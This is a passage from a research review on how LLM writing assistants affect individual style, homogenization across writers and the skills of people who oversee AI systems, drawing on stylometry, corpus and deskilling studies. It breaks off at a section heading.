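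Baumler and colleagues used LUAR to compare the drafts, before and after editing, with what each person had written alone. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the writer's unassisted style and 0.41 further from typical LLM text. Drafts also moved more toward their own editor's style than toward other people's, so participants weren't just making the text sound more human.

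But the edited drafts were still much closer to LLM text than to the writer's own, by 1.43 standard deviations. Participants nevertheless rated their edited drafts as representing their style just as well as the texts they had written alone (average difference 0.01 standard deviations, 95% CI −0.17 to 0.19). Their ratings of individual texts correlated only weakly with LUAR's measurements (0.24).

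Either the writers missed something or LUAR measured features they don't care about, and Baumler and colleagues take both possibilities seriously. People may check a draft for well-known signs of AI, such as dashes, and overlook how often it uses "which". But a bride who has added the right memories and removed the wrong adjectives could reasonably say that the vows sound like her, regardless of how often they use function words. Readers who know the writer could help settle this, but the study didn't include any.

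LUAR's measurements are also somewhat noisy. When Baumler and colleagues tested it on the unassisted texts, it matched a text to another by the same person 45% of the time among 81 candidates. That is far better than the 1% expected by chance, but it means that even without AI assistance, a person's text was often closer to someone else's than to another of their own. Each person's two reference texts were also written for different tasks from the edited ones, and someone may apologize in one style and propose a toast in another. This could make the edited drafts look less like their writers' work than they are. It is less likely to explain why the drafts looked so much like LLM text, because the LLM texts used for comparison also came from those other tasks.

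The sample probably makes editing look more effective than it is, because Baumler and colleagues excluded anyone who never changed a draft. Requiring everyone to spend time on the text may also have affected the results. The heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment had no such requirement, and they felt less of their own voice in their essays. Required editing may do more to restore writers' feeling that a text has their personal style than to restore the style itself.

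When asked how they would want to write such texts in future, 58 of the 81 participants chose to edit an AI draft, 20 chose to write alone and three chose to use an AI draft unedited.

### Generated text, edited text and detection

When an LLM writes a text from scratch, it chooses every word, so its style appears throughout. When it edits someone else's text, the result depends on what the person wrote, the instruction they gave and how much the model changed. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 generated by LLMs and 273,000 edited by LLMs, using 14 simple features including vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length.

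Generated texts had a consistent profile across eight models and five kinds of writing. Their vocabulary was about two standard deviations more varied than that of human texts, and their words were about one standard deviation more evenly distributed. Edited texts had a different profile. Their vocabulary was only slightly more varied than in the originals, and their words were a little less evenly distributed. The share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, fell sharply, which was the largest effect of editing.

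A simple classifier using the 14 features separated human from generated text with an AUC of 0.97, but human from edited text with an AUC of only 0.80. Given one human text and one edited text, it would rank them in the wrong order about one time in five.

The fall in content words contradicts van Nuenen's finding that models rewriting personal stories used fewer function words and so a larger share of content words. The two studies used different models, kinds of text and instructions, any of which could explain the conflict. Even within Shan and colleagues' study, one of the three editing models changed several features in a different direction from the other two. A detector that looks for a single sign of AI editing is therefore likely to fail when the model or the request changes.

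Detectors built for the purpose do better. EditLens, a neural model trained to estimate how much an AI has edited a text, separated human from edited text with an AUC of 0.97. It detected 91% of edited texts and wrongly flagged 5% of human ones. The test may have been somewhat easy for it, because Shan and colleagues made the edits with instructions from the EditLens paper.

Even those error rates can make a large share of accusations false when AI editing is uncommon. In a batch of 200 essays of which an AI had edited 20, such a detector would catch about 18 but also flag about nine of the 180 that students had written alone, so about a third of the accusations would be false. Knowing that an AI edited an essay also doesn't tell a teacher whether the student's own style survives in it. Malik and Awan point out that a heavily rewritten message can be hard both to trace to its author and to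 recognize as AI-assisted.

### A change in how someone writes alone

Suppose Sam runs every email through a chatbot for two years. The emails may stop sounding like Sam in the first week, while the notes Sam writes without it don't change. In that case, the chatbot has removed Sam's style only from particular texts, and Sam can restore it by writing without the chatbot. But the notes may gradually change too, as Sam starts using words like "cannot" and "additionally" in them.

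The experiments on rewriting and editing show the immediate loss of recognizable style from particular texts. They don't measure slower change in the writer, because Malik and Awan and van Nuenen had LLMs rewrite existing texts, and Baumler and colleagues collected unassisted writing in only one session. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a study of how LLM rewriting weakens the traces of a writer's native language, raises the possibility that familiarity with LLM text gradually influences how people write, but does not test it. Changes in authors' published work can't show whether this happens either if nobody knows which sentences an assistant wrote or edited.

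To show that people's unaided style has changed, researchers would need to sample their unaided writing repeatedly, starting before they use an assistant regularly. They would need several samples each time, because anyone's style varies from one text to the next. The samples would also need to be reasonably long. In a German benchmark that Wang describes, programs that check whether two texts have the same author improved steadily as the texts grew from 25 words to 900.

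Writing samples have to be produced under the same conditions if their styles are to be compared. Wang reports that in one experiment, 18 people typed new essays into a web browser, and these differed from their existing formal writing on 12 of 15 common features, with simpler words and shorter sentences. A researcher who compared an employee's old reports with a new supervised test could therefore find a large change in style that had nothing to do with AI.

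A writer's style also changes with age. For six nineteenth-century French novelists, a program's average confidence that two books had the same author fell from 0.95 when the books appeared within a year of each other to 0.81 when they were fifteen years apart. So the study needs a comparison group that writes without an assistant over the same period, preferably with writers randomly assigned to each group.

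In a hypothetical study, samples written by one person in the same month differ by an average Delta of 0.6. A year later, the new samples of people without an assistant differ from their old ones by 0.8, and those of people with an assistant by 0.9. The assistant group has changed by 0.3 and the other group by 0.2, so the estimated effect of the assistant is 0.1. The researchers would then have to check whether the new samples are also closer to the assistant's prose, because a participant's style could have changed for another reason, such as reading a lot of detective novels.

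The comparison group will still read some AI-written text in emails and on websites. If reading such text changes how people write, both groups' writing will become more like it, and the experiment will measure only the additional effect of using an assistant. A delayed follow-up would show whether any change lasts.

A change in style would not by itself be deskilling. Sam could start using commas the way the assistant does and still write as well as ever. Sam could also lose the ability to organize a report while keeping every old habit of style. Testing for deskilling would require independent readers to rate the quality of the same unaided samples.

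## Homogenization across writers

If Sam and Dana both run their emails through the same chatbot, each may lose some of their own style, and their emails may start to resemble each other. Homogenization is this rise in similarity between texts by different writers. Because it is a property of a group, nobody can detect it by reading one person's text, and each writer may be happy with their own.

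### Three essays about the library

Suppose three students argue for opening the town library on Sundays. Working alone, one writes that some people work the other six days, another that students need somewhere quiet, and the third that older people need somewhere warm. Then all three ask the same chatbot for more reasons. It gives each of them the same two, that the building stands empty on Sundays and that visitors would spend money in nearby shops.

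| | Alone | With the chatbot, keeping their own reason | With the chatbot, dropping their own reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in each essay | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Different reasons in the whole group | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Share of a pair's reasons that appear in both essays | 0% | 50% | 100% |

If three students each have a different reason in their essays to the town council, an AI assistant might suggest the same two extra points to all of them. A teacher marking the essays one at a time would see an improvement whether the students kept their own reasons or replaced them. The council would read the same two points in all three essays. If the students kept their own reasons, the council would still have more to consider than before, so a rise in similarity doesn't always mean that ideas have disappeared. If they dropped their own reasons, the council would lose three ideas, even though no individual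 essay would look worse.

### Measuring similarity and variety

To measure homogenization, researchers usually compare every text with every other and take the average. Three essays make three pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The similarity of a pair is often the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning:

> cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

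A · B means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For example, if each essay is represented by only two numbers, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. Two essays whose vectors point in the same direction have a similarity of 1.

Topic strongly affects this measure. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the average similarity was 0.15 for essays on different topics and 0.74 for essays on the same topic. Within a topic, it was 0.78 for essays answering the same question and 0.71 for essays answering different ones. A researcher who let one group choose its questions and gave the other group a single question would find a large difference in similarity even if neither group used AI. Genre has a similar effect, since cover letters are more alike than short stories.

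Researchers also measure lexical diversity, the variety of words within a text. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "The library should open and the library should stay open" has six different words out of ten, so its ratio is 0.6. The first five words have a ratio of 1. Longer texts repeat more words, so the ratio falls with length even if the writer's vocabulary stays the same.

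Text length also matters for historical comparisons. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) studied papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The typical paper grew from 2,704 words in 1982 to 10,973 in 2026. The researchers therefore also used measures designed to stay stable across lengths, including one that averages the ratio over a moving 500-word window, and repeated the analysis on the first 1,500 words of each paper.

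Lexical diversity can't measure homogenization, even when researchers correct it for length. After the students consult the chatbot, their essays probably use a wider range of words, but they are also more alike. To measure shared wording directly, Kosch and colleagues counted four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers from the same year. They had to correct the count twice. At first, they compared fewer papers from recent years than from early ones, which created a false decline in sharing, because sharing rises with the number of papers. Then they found that the most common phrases in 2020 came from the publisher's copyright notice.

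### Co-writing experiments

The early experiments had much the same result as the library example. According to Kosch and colleagues, Padmakumar and He (2024) found that argumentative essays became less diverse across authors when people wrote them with an LLM trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI-generated ideas made individual stories better but also more similar. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a brainstorming experiment in which each ChatGPT user had more ideas, but the group's ideas converged because the LLM gave different people similar suggestions.

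Writers who use AI can also converge toward one group's existing style. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied Indian and American writers and found that AI suggestions pushed writing toward Western styles. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) summarizes research of this kind as showing a shift toward the styles that the underlying AI represents more strongly. If so, most of the convergence comes from people who don't already write like the assistant.

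*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* points out that much of this research compares purely human texts with purely AI-generated ones. For example, a study of 2,200 college admissions essays found that each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay. But applicants who use AI may change what it gives them, which could restore some of the variety.

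*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) measured how much difference such changes make. In two experiments, the AI's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another, by embedding measures, than the texts people submitted. Even so, in 19 of 28 tests, the submitted texts were significantly more alike than texts people had written without AI. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, but the tests reuse the same texts, so they aren't 28 separate confirmations. When people edited AI-assisted short stories, they mostly varied the wording, while the narrative structure stayed similar.

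The researchers sensibly recalculated each result with one participant left out at a time, because each person belongs to many pairs and one unusual writer affects every pair that includes them. In the more constrained of the two writing tasks, they also compared AI users who had different incentives. One group's texts were significantly more diverse than the other's on six of seven embedding measures, so at least some of the convergence depends on what people are trying to achieve.

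Contractor and Reyes found that essays by students with AI access were no more alike than essays by students without it. In the July version of their paper, average similarity was 0.774 without AI access and 0.001 higher with it. For comparison, essays answering the same question were about 0.07 more similar than essays answering different questions on the same topic. The October 2026 revision doubles the estimate of how much AI access improved the first essays, from 0.17 to 0.34 standard deviations, but still reports no homogenization.

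Their explanation, also from the July version, is that customer-service work and brainstorming lead people toward the same correct answers or obvious ideas, whereas essay questions allow many good responses. This could explain why their result differs from the finding that AI made customer-support agents' language more alike. It doesn't explain Doshi and Hauser's result, because a short story allows at least as many good responses as an essay on carbon capture.

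How the students used AI explains this better. In the logs, 56% of those with access asked it to explain concepts and only 29% had it draft text. At that rate, both writers would have used AI drafts in only about 8% of pairs, and those pairs could be very similar without raising the average similarity much. An experiment should find far more convergence if everyone starts from an AI draft than if people can use the tool as they like. The students without AI also had the same introductory reading as everyone else, which probably made their essays fairly similar even without AI.

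Homogenization could accelerate as adoption grows, because when the share of people using AI drafts doubles, the share of pairs of writers who both use them roughly quadruples. A null result from a group where few people had AI write for them is therefore weak evidence about an office where nearly everyone does.

### Excess vocabulary

Outside experiments, researchers rarely know who used AI, so they look for changes in large collections of text. Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined word frequencies in more than 15 million English-language biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and found that several words became much more common in 2024. According to *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026), these words included ordinary ones such as "potential" and "crucial" as well as rarer ones such as "delves" and "underscores".

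Excess-vocabulary analysis compares a word's actual frequency with the frequency expected from its trend in earlier years. Suppose a word is expected in 1.2% of abstracts but appears in 5.2%, an excess of four percentage points. If nothing else made the word more popular, LLMs must have written or edited at least 4% of the abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because an LLM can edit an abstract without adding that word.

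The method estimates how much text AI has affected, but the words it depends on go out of date quickly. In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. "Underscore" also rose from 2022 to 2024, but kept rising afterward. Newer models use different phrases, which a search for "delve" would miss. In papers on natural language processing (NLP), "rather than" appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026, according to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026). In the same study, GPT-6-sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of the 2026 papers and used the phrase 2.24 times per 1,000 words.

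### Trends before and after ChatGPT

Writing was changing before LLMs, so a simple comparison of averages before and after 2022 can mistake an old trend for an effect of AI. An interrupted time series estimates the earlier trend and tests whether it changed after a particular event. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used this equation for each feature of writing:

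> average this month = starting level + β₁ × months since the start + β₂ × (1 if ChatGPT is out, otherwise 0) + β₃ × months since its release + remainder

Suppose a word's frequency was rising by 0.1 a month, jumped by 0.5 when ChatGPT came out, and then rose by 0.3 a month. Then β₁ is 0.1, β₂ is 0.5 and β₃ is 0.2, because the monthly rise is 0.2 greater than before.

Hubarava and Ineichen analyzed the abstracts of 638,937 preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review). About 403,000 were on AI, and the rest were on statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. After November 2022, word length increased faster in all four fields. The school grade needed to read the abstracts, as estimated by a formula, also rose faster, by an extra 0.54 grades a year in AI and 0.17 in medicine. Sentences within an abstract also became more alike in how deeply their phrases were nested.

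Some of the published effects look huge because they are measured in standard deviations of past monthly averages. One example is an increase of 6.1 standard deviations a year in the slope for the word "across" in AI abstracts. For the school-grade formula, the figures for AI abstracts imply that one standard deviation was only about 0.16 grades, far less than the difference between two typical authors.

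The timing fits ChatGPT's release in November 2022 fairly well. In 19 of 20 representative comparisons, the slope changed more at that date than at earlier test dates. But the slope often changed somewhat at the earlier dates too, and there was no comparison group of scientists without access to ChatGPT. Hubarava and Ineichen therefore don't attribute the changes to LLMs. Machine translation, editorial practices and ordinary fashion could all have contributed.

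These trends also don't necessarily show homogenization. If three writers' words average 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8 letters, and each writer's average rises by 0.3, the averages are as far apart as before. Hubarava and Ineichen say their results are compatible with homogenization but don't demonstrate it directly.

### Conference papers and student reports

Kosch and colleagues tested for homogenization more directly, using the full text of 14,262 CHI papers from 1982 to 2026. From 2021–2023 to 2024–2026, average word length rose by 5% and a standard reading-ease score fell by 24%. Function words alone separated papers from before and after 2024 with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.58 for an arbitrary split at 2014.

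They conclude that it did not homogenize, partly because length-matched lexical diversity rose by 19%. The library essays show that higher lexical diversity doesn't settle the question. The evidence from shared phrases is more relevant. In samples of 25 papers, the share of four-word sequences that appeared in more than one paper had stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for a decade. It was between 0.42% and 0.45% every year from 2021 to 2025, then fell back to 0.39% in 2026.

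That small rise is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because it started three years before the first CHI papers whose authors could have used it, and it vanished when AI use should have been at its highest. But the 2026 figure comes from a single conference, and counting phrases can't detect papers that make the same argument in different words. The number of papers also almost doubled, from 879 in 2023 to 1,703 in 2026, which brought in many new authors and may have hidden some convergence among earlier authors.

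NLP papers seem to have become less lexically diverse, contrary to the CHI results. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) compared 20,259 papers from 2020–2022 with 17,501 from mid-2023 to 2024. They also had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages that researchers wrote before ChatGPT's release. The later papers and the AI-edited passages tended to have longer words and somewhat lower lexical diversity, though not on every measure. Many of the same general words also became more common in both, whereas technical terms mostly changed in frequency only in the papers. The shared changes make LLM editing a likely cause of the stylistic shift. The conflict with the CHI results may come from different measures, shorter passages or the older model.

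Colando and colleagues studied writers who all did the same assignment, an advantage over the studies of published papers. They collected 1,619 data-analysis reports written between 2021 and 2025 for one statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, with the same four datasets to choose from each time. Reports from 2024–2025 contained more present participles, such as "highlighting", than those from 2021–2022 (by 0.93 standard deviations) and longer words (by 0.89). Both are typical of LLM text. Of 97 verbs that LLMs use heavily, 39 became significantly more common and four less common. Uses of "enhance" rose from 14 to 122.

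The reports changed most at the beginning and end. A classifier's average confidence that the last fifth of a report matched the old student style fell from 75% to 61%, while for the middle fifth it fell only from 97% to 94%. Students may want more help with introductions and conclusions than with describing a regression. Most reports were somewhere between the old student style, LLM text and articles by professional statisticians. Colando and colleagues measured how close the reports came to these reference texts, so the reports could all have moved toward LLM text without becoming more alike in other respects.

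*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* studies differences between groups of writers by looking for traces of authors' native languages in scientific abstracts. Abstracts written after LLMs appeared had fewer of these traces than earlier ones, and having an LLM rewrite abstracts removed even more. The paper treats the rewriting result as an upper limit because real authors use various tools and don't put every abstract through the same one.

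### Writers who kept their earlier style

Averages can also hide people who changed in opposite directions. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, followed 2,100 people who posted on Discord, an online chat service, both before and after ChatGPT's release. They measured how surprising each person's writing was to two language models, one trained only on text from before 2022 and one from 2024:

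> gap = surprise per character to the older model − surprise per character to the newer model

A rise in this gap means someone's writing has become easier for the newer model to predict, relative to the older one. Doshi and Li treat this as a sign of a more AI-like style. They combined the gap with measures such as sentence length and vocabulary, then used a program to look for groups of people whose writing had changed in similar ways.

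The program put 370 people (18%) in a group whose writing had become more AI-like, which Doshi and Li call Adopters. Another 442 (21%), the Resistors, kept the complexity of their earlier writing, and 866 (41%), the Pragmatists, changed their style only moderately while writing more about AI. The other 422 didn't fit any group. Doshi and Li didn't ask anyone about their motives, so a person labeled a Resistor may simply never have thought about AI while chatting about a video game.

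The average gap on Discord rose by 23% by mid-2023, then fell by 18% from its peak, which would return it almost to its starting level. Doshi and Li suggest that people began avoiding phrases that sounded like AI. Newer assistants may also have written in ways that the 2024 model recognized less well.

The study is good evidence against a uniform shift toward AI style, at least in casual chat. It is weaker evidence that the three groups are responses to AI, because people's writing also drifts for other reasons. Applying the same method to two periods before ChatGPT would show how many apparent Adopters and Resistors ordinary drift can produce. Recent slang and subjects also affect the measure, because they appear in the newer model's training data but not in the older one's. Doshi and Li balanced the topics across the two periods, which should reduce this problem.

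### More AI text or changed writers

Collections of text can become more AI-like because AI writes more of the text or because people have started to write like AI even without using it, and it is hard to tell which. In the statistics reports, no student used "underscore" in 2021–2022, but it appeared 35 times in the 758 reports from 2024–2025. Those uses appeared in at most 5% of the reports, so a few students pasting from ChatGPT could explain the increase, even if every other student wrote as before.

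The brief popularity of "delve" also looks more like a change in tools and editing than in people's own vocabulary. If researchers had absorbed the word, they probably wouldn't all have dropped it within two years. Colando and colleagues describe a similar rise and fall of eight AI-associated words in British psychology students' reports. The fall may have happened because students were trying to hide their use of AI.

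Speech is better evidence of a change in people, because an assistant can't edit a spontaneous conversation. According to Kosch and colleagues, Yakura and colleagues found words associated with ChatGPT becoming more common in spontaneous academic speech on podcasts. They linked the rise to ChatGPT's release using a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without ChatGPT from a weighted mix of comparison data chosen to match the earlier trend.

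This makes it plausible that assistants have some influence on unaided language. But speakers can pick up a word from colleagues or from papers they read without using an assistant themselves. Adopting a few of the same words also doesn't mean that people have the same ideas or organize them in the same way.

The most direct test is to take AI away and compare what people produce without it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this with 61 college students in *When ChatGPT is gone*. For five days, 31 students used ChatGPT on creative tasks, such as listing unusual uses for everyday objects, while the other 30 worked without it. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and seventh days and again about a month later.

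At the start, average similarity between answers was about the same within the ChatGPT group (0.35) and the other group (0.36). A month later, it was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others. Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT users' gain in creativity disappeared but the homogenization persisted.

This is the strongest claim of lasting homogenization in unaided work, but it rests on a small, flawed study. The 465 pairs come from only 31 ChatGPT users, so a test that treats the pairs as independent will make chance differences look significant. The final task was part of a follow-up survey, not a laboratory session, so some students could have used ChatGPT for it. The creativity results are also inconsistent. One table gives average novelty scores of 2.40 and 2.56 for the final task, while another reports a difference of 3.69 between the groups.

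Lists of uses for a sponge are also very different from essays. Students who had seen ChatGPT's suggestions for several other objects might remember the kinds of uses it proposed without any change in how they write essays. There seems to be no published replication.

The essays that students wrote without AI in Contractor and Reyes's study partly test whether using AI has a lasting effect on style. A week after the first session, the difference in how much text a detector flagged as AI-generated had disappeared, and the small differences in length and vocabulary had mostly faded. But those students had used AI in only one session, so the result can't rule out an effect from years of daily use.

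Schools and universities may already hold better evidence in their archives of handwritten exams. Researchers could compare how similar students' answers were to one another before 2022 and are now, using courses that set much the same question every year. Students can't paste from a chatbot in a supervised exam, so AI-written text could explain a rise in similarity only if they had memorized it beforehand. A change in teaching could also explain the rise, so researchers would need to know which students had used AI during the year.

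## What the findings imply for people who oversee AI systems

An overseer is a person responsible for judging an AI system's work and correcting or stopping it. Suppose an AI system drafts a city's decisions on applications for emergency housing, and the caseworkers who used to write those decisions now check the drafts. Losing some writing skill might not matter in itself, because the system writes well. But if the caseworkers learned to recognize bad decisions by writing decisions themselves, they may also gradually get worse at checking the drafts.

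Psychologists knew of this problem long before LLMs. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at industrial plants and aircraft where machines had taken over routine control and people stayed to handle faults. Operators in this role need more skill than usual because they step in when something has already gone wrong. But skills deteriorate without use, and people learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. In this report's terms, the first generation risks skill decay, while later ones risk failure to acquire the skills.

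Watching for faults is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company automated a decision because the machine decides better than the operator, the operator can't check each step and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable.

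The comparison is loose, because a caseworker has something new to read every few minutes and doesn't need an operator's fine sense of timing. The worry about practice still applies to caseworkers.

### The argument in four premises

1. Overseeing an AI system takes people who can understand its work, judge it and explain their objections to it.
2. People build and keep these abilities through practice, including the practice of writing out their own reasoning.
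3. Routinely delegating work to AI reduces that practice.
4. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

If all four claims are true, organizations that routinely delegate writing to AI will end up with worse overseers. The evidence for the claims is uneven, and each faces a serious objection.

### Whether AI can do the checking

A caseworker needs to understand a draft to see that it applies the wrong income limit. They also need to explain the objection, because a manager may not overturn a fluent two-page decision just because the caseworker feels something is wrong. Bainbridge noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it grows too large to control, and recommended that automatic systems fail obviously. LLMs often don't fail obviously, since a wrong decision can be as well written as a right one.

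The strongest objection is that AI can help people check AI. A second system could compare each draft with the application and flag any document that the draft wrongly calls missing, so the caseworker would need to know less. This seems right for errors that are easy to define, but someone still has to decide whether each flag is correct and notice what both systems missed. Bainbridge similarly asked who notices when an alarm system isn't working.

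How much this matters depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. *Cognitive Debt* assumes that AI errors tend to occur together because systems share training data and users share ways of working. It also describes a loop in which people under pressure to produce use more AI to fix AI failures, and so become more dependent on it. This model is theoretical, though, and a city could choose a checker built quite differently from the system that writes the drafts.

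An experiment could settle much of this by having caseworkers review the same drafts with and without an AI checker. The drafts would have to include some errors that the checker misses. If caseworkers with the checker caught more errors overall, and at least as many of the errors the checker missed, the city could manage with overseers who have less expertise than the first premise suggests they need.

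### Whether judging depends on doing

Some of the best evidence on practice and judgment comes from programming, where researchers can test whether people find errors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. More than half had coded for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and the assistant, which ran GPT-4o, could write correct code for both.

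Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the library's main ideas and could read and find errors in code that used it. These skills all matter for supervising AI-written programs. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = .010). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the coding task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

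Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores were 24% to 39% for the three patterns in which people mostly left the coding or debugging to the AI, and 65% to 86% for the three in which people asked for explanations or asked only about concepts. But each average comes from two to seven people, who chose their own way of working.

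The quiz came right after a single session, so the experiment shows that the AI users learned less, not that they lost anything they already knew. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which may have discouraged the AI users from reading the code they received.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, from November 2026, tested how well people understood code they had just produced. Each of 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short program alone, produced another with a chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three programs, using a ready-made version of the third, and participants looked for the errors without AI.

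| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking | Share of marked passages that weren't errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

After adjustment for the task and the person's experience, participants needed about 22% less time per error in code they had written alone than in code from the chatbot (p = .043). The last row is the closest to an overseer's job, because the caseworker didn't write the draft or even ask for it. (That comparison is slightly unfair, since the unseen code had five errors and the others had four.)

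However, memory explains a lot of the advantage. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors they caught in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot code. An overseer can't remember the correct version of a draft that was wrong from the start. The experiment therefore shows that knowing a particular piece of work helps people find errors in it, but doesn't show that using AI makes people worse at finding errors in general. The programs were also very short, and participants looked for the errors soon after producing the code.

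People may also be able to judge work they couldn't produce. Plenty of good theater critics can't act, and a caseworker who has never written a decision could still check one against a table of income limits. Clear conventions help too. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 software developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 at work. Developers understood AI-written code better when they had helped write it or when it followed their team's shared conventions, and seniority made little difference.

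Tables and conventions help mainly with errors that somebody has anticipated. They help less when a draft leaves out the best argument for an applicant, because the caseworker has to think of that argument unprompted, which is much closer to writing. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people who had adopted an AI's arguments reasoned less well in their next unaided essay, though nobody tested how well they judged other people's essays. Overseers probably need writing practice more for noticing omissions than for catching wrong facts, but this is an inference.

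A city could test whether overseers need to write decisions themselves in order to judge them. Half its new caseworkers would write decisions for six months, while the other half would spend the same hours checking drafts and learning what they missed. If the second group then caught as many errors as the first, including omissions, overseers wouldn't need the writing practice.

### Doctors who already had the skill

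The programmers were learning something new, whereas the doctors in the Polish study described earlier had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before their centers introduced an AI tool and in 22.4% afterward. The tool was on for some days and off for others, so the doctors never stopped working unaided. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding a growth in an unassisted procedure were 31% lower after the tool was introduced (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

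This is harder to interpret because, with the tool on, the doctors found growths in 25.3% of procedures, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look helpful in trials partly because using it makes doctors worse on the days they work without it. But something unrelated to AI may also have lowered detection on all days.

One possible explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centers used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences between patients that they could measure, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks that others probably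 remained. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found.

Rates fell most at the centers where they started highest, as one would expect if luck had raised those starting rates. The doctors found about as many advanced growths per procedure as before (0.063, compared with 0.062), so the decline was mainly in less advanced ones.

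*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, the Norwegian trial, found no such decline. Its six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterward. This is weaker reassurance than it seems, because the confidence interval for the last comparison includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI also didn't raise these doctors' detection rate while they used it, and people who pay little attention to a tool have little reason to lose skill because of it.

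The Norwegian researchers suggest another explanation, which is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A loss that disappears once people stop using the tool might be mostly due to attention or motivation. It would still matter for caseworkers, who use the system every day and have to catch its errors while using it.

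The search reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine only in the Polish study. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a longer example from accounting, a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system didn't use AI, and some forgetting is unsurprising after ten years, but a decade is closer to the length of a career than three months is.

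### What people do with the time they save

Delegating the writing could give a caseworker more time to practice checking, which may be the skill an overseer needs. The program-comprehension experiment gives little sign that this happens automatically. The chatbot cut average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, but screen recordings showed no obvious increase in testing or other checks. Ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially. This may be because they had no responsibility for the code afterward.

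Developers with real responsibilities, by contrast, said in Latif and colleagues' study that checking took up much of the time AI had saved them. Yet all but one of the 116 people surveyed had accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. We can't conclude much from that figure alone, since most experienced developers have probably accepted buggy code from a colleague too. People who said they read the code carefully reported fewer such bugs, but both the careful reading and the bugs were self-reported.

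People can also delegate without losing practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles, some with AI hints that cost them a small part of their reward. Once the hints were removed, people who had been offered the cheapest hints were as accurate as those who had never had any, but took longer over each puzzle (112 seconds, compared with 92). People who had spent more of their time working alone before asking for a hint tended to improve more, while the number of hints they asked for made no clear difference. A caseworker who thinks through the file before opening the AI draft might therefore keep most of the practice.

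Employers largely decide whether saved time goes into checking. If a city responds to faster drafting by halving its number of caseworkers, those who remain have no extra time to check. Comparing logs of how long caseworkers spend on each draft with the share of errors they catch would show whether they check more and whether it helps.

### Whether training can replace lost practice

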